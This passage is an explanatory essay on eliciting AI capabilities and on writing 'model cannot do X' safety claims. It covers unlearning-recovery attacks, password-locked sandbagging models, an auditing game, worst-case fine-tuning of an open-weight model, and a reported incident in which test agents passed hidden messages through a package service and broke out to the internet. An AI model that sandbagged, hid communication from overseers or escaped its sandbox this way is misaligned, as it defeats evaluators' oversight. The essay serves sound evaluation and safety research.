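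On ordinary text prediction, though, the models did slightly worse with one-vector prompts than with no prompt, and Nordby suggests that noisy or incomplete training was the cause. Hsu and Lai's random network is a clearer example of training failure, because good soft prompts existed but gradient training didn't find them.

Nordby also overstates the case in arguing that a model can't hide its workings from soft prompts, since the same kind of optimisation built the model. Suppose an ability appeared only for prompts with one particular SHA-256 value. Small changes to a soft prompt wouldn't show whether it was getting closer to a match, so the optimisation would have nothing to guide it. Training the weights might still succeed, because it could bypass the hash check.

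No comparable inequality holds for training the weights. Some setting of the weights may well reproduce the best prompt's result, but training may not find it from the examples available. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a case where training did far worse than prompting with the same material. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that named an invented celebrity and then described them. Given a description and four names, the model almost never chose the right name, doing much worse than guessing. It always chose names that had come after descriptions during training. When the researchers put the same sentences in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right.

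An evaluator who had only fine-tuned the model on these sentences would have badly underestimated what a user could get it to do by pasting them into the prompt. But this training taught the model facts without giving it practice at the task. After model-written rephrasings and reversals were added to the training data, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting. The sensible precaution is to train the model on examples of the task itself, posed as users would pose it, and then also try good prompts on the trained model.

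### Fine-tuning against the best known prompts

Che and colleagues tested the argument directly. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saving versions at several stages. Together with one published model, this gave them 65 models. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of attack on the weights or internal activations. The better of their two main fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also supplied an attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

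The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. For each unlearning method, the table includes the version that best combined forgetting with general usefulness.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
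| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator using only prompts would probably have concluded that representation rerouting had erased the knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, and for six of the eight methods a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One update could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. TAR resisted the attacks better, but this result is unremarkable because the TAR model scored only 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

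On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack did better than any attack on the weights or activations. This is probably because the prompt attacks used 64 questions of the same kind as those in the test, while the main fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, which contain no multiple-choice questions. The gap is only four points, but it shows that an evaluator can't assume training will outperform prompting when the training examples don't resemble the test.

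These results compare fine-tuning with the best prompts that particular attacks found, and better prompts could exist. The 65 models are mostly successive stages of eight methods applied to one small model, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent trials. The five exceptions against AISI's attack deserve more weight than the 64 successes, because evaluators worry most about attacks that nobody on their team has seen.

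### Standing in for the user and for the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which depend on different premises. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get out of a model, and it works if the testers are better at elicitation than the users. For instance, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The team can't outdo everyone who publishes new elicitation techniques, but it can read the same publications and rerun its tests. This approach works only while the developer controls the weights and can respond to a worse result.

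Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a model might do on the inputs it gets in real use, whether or not anyone skilled is trying to elicit it. A model could do badly in a test and well in deployment because it is sandbagging, or because it learned to imitate people and so performs only at a human level when asked for its best. The evaluator therefore needs a version of the model that does at least as well as the original might in deployment.

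One way to get such a version is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This may be enough if underperformance is so widespread that general training would already have removed it. It won't remove underperformance limited to a few dangerous tasks. For those, Redwood Research considers fine-tuning on the task, which also rests on assumptions.

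Training can correct a model's underperformance on the test only if the model also underperforms on the training examples. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. A model that holds back on only one task has an even chance of keeping that ability hidden, because the task is as likely to be assigned to testing as to training.

Training also has to penalise underperformance, which requires people who can demonstrate or recognise better work. A model that imitates an expert will tend to perform like the expert, even if it could have done better in its own way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Teaching them to work like the humans might have made them worse. *The no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism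 Forum, makes the ability to demonstrate or recognise better work central. If the hypothesis holds, evaluators can get a model's real performance on tasks they can check, even if the model is working against them. They would still need to identify in advance the cases where the hypothesis fails.

Even a good training signal may not remove all the underperformance. There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may hold back so rarely that correcting it barely improves the training score. Some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, might emerge without any training on tasks that long, and evaluators might have no practical way to train for them. A model might also resist reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own attempts.

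Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures like these than about deliberate interference with training. To measure how often such failures happen, evaluators need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it perform well. This excludes prompts that supply the capability themselves, such as a translation request with a French–English dictionary pasted in. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

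The researchers created hidden capabilities on purpose. In the main experiments, they trained models with seven billion weights to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried different methods of recovering the ability without the password. Comparing each result with the model's score when given the password shows how much of the ability that method failed to recover.

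On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides so little information.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their score with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's for Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score after such training may reflect the quality of the demonstrations more than the limits of the model being tested.

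Rewarding the locked model for correct answers, without giving it demonstrations, recovered most of its coding ability. This worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that produced few correct answers to reward. The method failed altogether when the locked model gave random output.

The lock could have been superficial because fine-tuning had only just added it, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models with the lock from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, also compared elicitation methods on password-locked models, and fine-tuning again worked best.

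### A blind test

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, led by AISI, in which the people doing the elicitation, the blue team, had to work out which of five models prepared by a red team were sandbagging. Two were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated a model about a ninth of their size. One of these, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the other, Oak, only on a set of hacking puzzles. The remaining three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

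In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying new prompts, and classified only one model correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Prompting misled the team because even irrelevant prompts raised some honest models' scores, and two honest models improved more than Cedar.

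For the second phase the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train. It fine-tuned Cedar on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking puzzle, and finished with two of the five models right. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 percentage points. A single correct demonstration was therefore enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. (The method kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which flatters it a little.)

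Training on a different task did not always improve hacking. Cedar's hacking improved by 17 points after training on a science question, but training Oak on reasoning problems did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked performance in the others, but their models were underperforming in all of those areas. Oak was not underperforming on reasoning in the same way, so training on reasoning had little to correct. An evaluator who can't build examples of the dangerous task itself will probably miss what a model like Oak can do.

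Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the capability tests mostly declined. This kind of training had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that those studies trained on requests much closer to the tests.

The blue team had a harder job in some respects than an evaluator who only wants an upper bound, because it had to work out whether a model had been hiding its ability. The evaluator only needs the score after training, whatever made it rise. Taylor and colleagues likewise conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The main game had only two sandbagging models, both made from the same original, so the results don't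 show how often one demonstration would fail.

### When training supplies the ability

Fine-tuning can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a model an ability it didn't have. In the auditing games, one demonstration raised an honest model's score on a hard science test by 10 points, and the small model the blue team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on reasoning. More than half of Oak's 35-point rise also went beyond what the red team had hidden, since its password raised the score by only 13 points.

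The clearest case is noughts and crosses. After training on one game, most of the models won or drew almost every time. Their opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves in the demonstration, which it could do without learning how to play.

For an upper bound on prompting, overestimating what the model can do is safer than underestimating it, though it leads to false alarms and unnecessary restrictions. But the evaluator can't use the score after training as a lower bound on what prompts can do. Anyone who claims that the released model already has an ability has to show that training brought it out rather than taught it.

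Excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues proposed, addresses this problem. For n training examples it is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), summed over i from 1 to n

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss, in bits, on the i-th correct answer when it first appears in training, and L is the finished model's average loss on new questions. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and training reduces the loss from 1 bit per answer, which is chance, to 0.1 bits. If the drop comes after ten examples, the EDL is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. If it comes after 500, the EDL is 450 bits. Both runs end at the same loss, but the first needed so little information that the model probably had most of the ability already.

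Donoway and colleagues also expect the information absorbed per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows when training elicits an ability. When training teaches an ability, they expect that this amount may rise at first, because the model has to collect several pieces before any of them helps with new questions. They report a test of this from a companion study, in which teaching models a skill such as multiplication beforehand meant that training on a later task elicited an ability instead of teaching one. This cut the information required by a factor of 10 to 100.

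The measure depends on the training procedure, so an inefficient procedure can make an existing ability look new. It also includes what the model learns about answer format, unless the evaluator scores only the part of each answer that matters. So far the theory covers learning from correct answers but not reinforcement learning.

A model that improves after training on a small amount of information didn't necessarily have the ability before. A player's moves in a game of noughts and crosses carry fewer than ten bits, yet that was enough to take models to nearly perfect scores. The amount of information would make this look like elicitation. The measure is more useful when the test is too varied for a model to pass by memorising a few bits.

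For the doctor's telephone number, the evaluator can avoid teaching the model the number by keeping it out of the training data. For example, the evaluator can take the copy of the model that has learned to withhold the numbers of a hundred invented doctors and fine-tune it to give out fifty of them. Those fifty contain no information about anyone else's number. If the model then gives the real doctor's number, the number was almost certainly already in the weights. If it doesn't, the evaluator can use the other fifty invented doctors to measure how strongly the failure suggests that the number is absent. If the model gives 45 of their numbers, its failure to give the real one justifies the same update as a failed search by a method that finds 90% of planted numbers.

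### Training an open model for the worst case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, teaching the model new abilities during an evaluation is no longer an error, because attackers can train it too. A limit on what prompts can elicit is then irrelevant, and the evaluator has to estimate what a determined group could train the model to do.

OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker by training gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

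The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist tasks with a web browser. For computer security, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser. They compared its results with those of OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields.

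Training made a large difference in biology. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have learned nothing about what it knew. But the trained version scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by only one point on that test. It was about level with o3 on tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, and was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

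In computer security, training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, none of the models succeeded without hints. The model hadn't been refusing these tasks before training, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but less so for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

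These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but they have gaps as evidence about the worst case, most of which the paper acknowledges. The training dataset was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training text, and an attacker might gain more by putting it back than by the kind of training OpenAI tried. The model also worked with simple tools, and this gap could be large, judging by how much GPT-4 Turbo improved at exploiting software flaws when given better scaffolding.

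The study gives a lower bound on what an attacker with the resources it describes can get from the model. It gives an upper bound only for groups that have less skill, data and money than OpenAI had in 2025 and use methods no better than those OpenAI tried.

Failed training is also weak evidence when the people doing it want it to fail. Developers who try to make open models resistant to harmful fine-tuning often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. *TamperBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. OpenAI's study instead aimed to make the model as dangerous as possible, but the company was still testing its own product. The result would be more convincing if an outside team had also done some of the training.

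### What the evaluator may claim

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a hosted model on 500 expert demonstrations of a dangerous task, and the fine-tuned model succeeds on 12% of new examples. Suppose also that the same procedure has recovered at least 90% of the hidden performance in 18 of 20 models that other people built to underperform. (These figures are invented.) The evaluator may then write, "We expect that no text prompt within the stated budget makes the original model succeed on much more than 12% of these tasks."

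The claim that no prompt will get much more out of a model than training did is a forecast with experimental support, but not proof, because a prompt might succeed where the training failed. The claim should be reported with the two models in which the procedure missed more than a tenth of the hidden performance, and with who made the demonstrations and how good they were. If the demonstrators would succeed only 15% of the time, a score of 12% is weak evidence of the model's limits, because the model may be better than they are. The model must have the same tools in the test as in real use, and "much more" must be replaced with a number that leaves a margin for the cases in which prompts have beaten training.

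If the score after training is 80% instead, the evaluator can claim that anyone who can fine-tune the model in this way can reach 80%. The evaluator won't know whether a user who can only prompt the model could also reach 80% until somebody finds a prompt that does.

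## Writing and judging a claim that a model cannot do something

Most people who rely on an evaluator's findings read only a few sentences about them in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Whether they should believe those sentences depends on how the evaluator reasoned from the test results to the conclusion. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have a standard way of setting out such reasoning, called a safety case.

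### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. "The model cannot do X" is a claim, a test score is evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Developers are most likely to leave out the argument, because a low score seems to need no explanation.

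An inability argument tries to show that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. (The main alternative is a control argument, which accepts that the model may have the ability and tries to show that safeguards will prevent harm anyway.) Suppose a company wants to make an inability argument about hacking for Heron, an invented model that it offers as an online service:

1. Threat: someone with little training might use Heron to break into the networks of small companies.
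2. Proxy task: testers can't attack real companies, so they ask Heron to take control of simulated office networks.
3. Elicitation: the testers get the best performance they can out of Heron, and it takes over 8% of the networks.
4. Margin: they estimate that better elicitation could raise this to 45% within six months.
5. Conclusion: the company's security experts had put the danger level at 50%, so Heron stays below it for those six months.

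A mistake at any step undermines the conclusion. For example, a score of 0% in step 3 would provide no evidence about a threat the testers forgot in step 1.

Lee and colleagues explain why a claim that a system cannot do something is harder to judge for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can check an aircraft control system against the specification they designed it to meet, but developers discover what a language model can do only after training it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when the model changes.

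### The assumptions behind each step

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind such an argument and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for a model that already exists.

The first is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat. A July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how models can find a route that people missed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for storing software packages. The models also reached the internet through that service and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face.

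The second assumption is that success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If Heron can't take over a simulated network but can talk an employee into revealing a password, the simulation was a bad proxy. The reverse error, where a model passes the proxy but fails at the real task, is less serious for safety because it only causes a false alarm.

The third assumption is adequate elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify all three assumptions when the risk is people misusing a model. They see no current way to justify the assumptions about proxies and elicitation for a model acting on its own.

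A claim about the next model needs further assumptions. Developers often look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor does appear first and the gap is long enough for a scheduled test to fall within it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that either condition holds.

They want regulators to stop development when a developer's justifications are inadequate. Since they also say that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, this would stop a great deal of work, and someone who thinks the risks are smaller will reject it. But one can reject the halt and still want the list. It costs a developer little to write down, and it lets an outsider see which assumption to attack. (Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold anything that might give attackers ideas.)

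### How developers word their claims

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross" its threshold for automated AI research and was not close to substituting for the company's own researchers. Its claims about weapons in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 are more guarded. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", which is about replacing the rare experts needed to design a new weapon.

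Writing that a claim has "some uncertainty" is honest but not very useful, because it could mean a 2% or a 30% chance of being wrong, and a reader would need very different precautions in each case.

The November card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, gives more evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders gave every team's report 3 out of 10 or less for feasibility. They estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

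Some of these numbers are evidence of danger and others are evidence against it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The complaint is justified, because if no result would have crossed the threshold, the exercise could not have refuted the claim. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to its products and tools rather than the model. Users may not have those problems next year, so the 3 out of 10 may be too low.

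Much of the conclusion seems to rest on the last model being below the threshold and this one being only moderately better. That is reasonable for one release, but ten moderate improvements in a row could take a model across the threshold without any single step looking alarming.

The conclusion can also depend on which threshold is chosen. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, and argues that Anthropic should have declared its research threshold crossed. A model could nearly double the pace of a research team without being able to replace anyone on it, so the claim that it "cannot substitute for our researchers" might be true but omit the speedup, which is what matters.

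According to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which takes this approach, the section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, beginning with "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A separate list of limitations includes the possibilities that this first claim is wrong and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is close to the declaration that Barnett and Thiergart asked for, and the report even makes "Threat modeling is sufficient" a separate claim. The drawback is that "unlikely" is harder to refute than a numerical threshold.

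OpenAI's framework ties its decisions to thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. But a threshold stated in words still needs a corresponding test result. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and OpenAI did not explain why these results left the model below the threshold. That year, Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The evidence it published was mostly scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

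Developers no longer claim that their models lack certain abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for computer security, the first of its models to do so. The argument for releasing Astra therefore has to rest on safeguards, and the relevant evidence is how much effort it takes to get past them.

### When somebody else got a higher score

The best-known failure of elicitation involves CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of security tests. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaws from 5% to 71% with better scaffolding, and to 100% with extra attempts. The original 5% was therefore no evidence of the model's limits, though the higher scores don't show that GPT-4 Turbo was a dangerous hacker, since the flaws were small exercises. Meta acknowledged the problem in the next version of its tests but still did little to improve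 elicitation.

A second case comes from RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, where the code a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same subset. The difference between the two testers' scores for the predecessor was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anyone using Anthropic's figures to judge how close its models were to automating research would have started from a score less than half of what METR had already obtained.

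Anthropic had given the model one attempt per task, which may account for some of the difference. The number of attempts can change a score considerably. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on the only AI research test it ran, then corrected it to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. A claim that a model cannot do something should use the higher score, because the lower one reflects only what a user gets from asking once.

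In these cases outsiders could see the problem only because somebody had run the same test twice. A developer that wants to keep its scaffolding secret can still offer a similar check by running it on a public benchmark where other people's scores with the same model are known. If the developer's scores are much lower than theirs, its scores on the private tests are probably too low as well.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that AISI's testers use. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, look for and fix gross failures, and keep the material used to develop prompts separate from the test. They also record techniques that didn't help, so a later reader can tell which techniques failed and which were never tried.

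### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The code also requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and to try to limit sandbagging. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test.

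California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because commitments such as acting "as appropriate" are hard to violate.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say whether a model that falls "short of" a threshold falls short by enough. The criteria are demanding for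 a young industry, and they measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do. Several companies have since revised their policies.

OpenAI responded to the new laws with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers models the company has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some it uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews its EU model reports at least every six months and revises them after further training or when a model goes into riskier products.

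OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and two reviews, one that a model must pass before staff can use it in their work and another before the public can use it. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak.

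This is progress in principle, because someone must now write the argument down before the decision. But OpenAI's staff still write the case and its leaders still accept it. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced a partial remedy, in which assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

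Readers need to know the terms of an outside evaluation to decide how much weight to give its conclusion. METR (2026) opens its summary on Mythos 5.2 by disclosing that the agreement was unpaid, that METR wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR also states that it had API access and some information from Anthropic. It concludes that it is uncertain but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research and development.

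### Setting the margin

The margin should be based on a record of how much too low earlier test scores were. To build this record, an evaluator collects past cases in which someone later beat a published score with the same weights on the same test.

These gains are better measured in odds than in percentage points, because a score of 90% can rise by only ten points. If the success rate is p, the odds are p / (1 − p). Going from 5% to 71% multiplies the odds by about 47, from 0.053 to 2.45.

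Suppose Heron's evaluators find 19 comparable tests and work out how much the odds of success rose in the six months after each one. The largest increase was sixfold. If Heron's increase comes from the same distribution as the other 19, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so there is a 5% chance that it is the largest, which would make it more than sixfold.

Heron took over 16 of 200 simulated networks, or 8%. Because 200 is a small sample, the true rate could be as high as about 12% (with 95% confidence), or odds of 0.136. Multiplying those odds by six gives 0.82, which is equivalent to the 45% success rate in the inability argument. Each of the two allowances has a 5% chance of being too small, so the chance that at least one is too small is at most 10%.

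The answer depends heavily on which past cases count as comparable. With Naptime's factor of 47 instead of six, Heron's rate could reach 86% and the argument would fail. Leaving Naptime out is defensible, since the original test involved hardly any elicitation and Heron's testers tried hard. But a developer can always find a reason to leave out an inconvenient case, so it should fix the list before it sees the model's score. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people publish large gains and forget about failed attempts, which makes the typical gain look bigger than it is.

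When there are too few cases, AISI offers a rougher guide. It cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5 to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. If Heron's developer knows that a tenfold increase in compute usually adds ten percentage points on this test, a twentyfold increase would add 13, raising the observed 8% to 21%. This is much lower than 45%, and I would not trust it alone, because a typical gain is a poor predictor of the largest one.

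### When a claim expires

The record of past gains covers six months, so Heron's margin does too. After that, the evaluators have to repeat the test or find a record that covers a longer period.

Some claims go out of date much faster. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for computer security. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that it did. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September but came out on 9 November. By then METR had published a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment. METR dates its observations, so readers can tell that they aren't its latest view.

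Some events should end a claim before its expiry date. If the developer gives Heron a web browser, trains it further, or lets customers fine-tune it, the old score describes a different system. A new search method may turn out not to help, so the evaluators should run it on Heron and withdraw the claim if it uses up the margin.

A test that takes teams of scientists is much harder to repeat than one a program can run overnight. In a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's finding on CB-2 depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for that threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Claims that rest on expensive trials will tend to stay in use after their evidence is out of date, unless the developer budgets for the next trial in advance.

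Released weights are the hardest case because people can keep using downloaded copies after the claim expires. The margin therefore has to cover everything people might learn to do with the model, including through further training, over the years it remains worth using. Records of gains over six months are not enough to set that margin.

### One claim, written twice

Heron's developer might write:

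> Extensive testing by experts found that Heron does not have dangerous cyber capabilities.

No observation could refute this claim. Even if a customer got Heron to break into a network, the developer could reply that the network was too easy or that one break-in isn't "dangerous". The sentence also omits what the experts tried and how long they spent.

The same evidence supports a longer statement:

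> We expect that, until 1 June 2027, nobody using Heron 2.1 through our public service will get it to take over more than half of the simulated office networks in our test set. This covers any text prompts of up to 500,000 tokens per network, with a command line as the only tool, from a person who spends up to $50,000 and three months preparing them. It does not cover fine-tuning. In November 2026 we trained a copy of Heron on 500 expert demonstrations, after removing its tendency to refuse, and it took over 16 of 200 new networks. The same procedure recovered at least 90% of the hidden performance in 18 of 20 models that outsiders had trained to underperform. In 19 earlier tests, better elicitation raised the odds of success at most sixfold within six months, which would take Heron to about 45%. We think the chance that we are wrong is at most 20%. We assume that a model that fails on these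 networks would also fail on real ones. We will withdraw this claim early if we change the model or its tools, offer fine-tuning, lose control of the weights, or learn of a search method that would close the gap between 45% and half.

The 20% is the sum of three allowances: 5% for the small sample, 5% for a record gain in elicitation, and 10% because the training procedure fell short on two of the 20 test models. This figure is rough and leaves out the chance that the simulated networks are a bad proxy. The developer has no data on that chance, so it states as an assumption that the proxy is good.

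Many readers will find a 20% chance of error too high for a model that could help criminals, and they may well be right. The first version of the claim was no safer, but readers had no way to object to it, and now they can ask for specific improvements. Testing on more networks would narrow the first allowance. Cutting the second from 5% to 1% would take 99 comparable past tests instead of 19. That many probably don't exist yet, so for that part the developer would do better to add safeguards than to keep testing.
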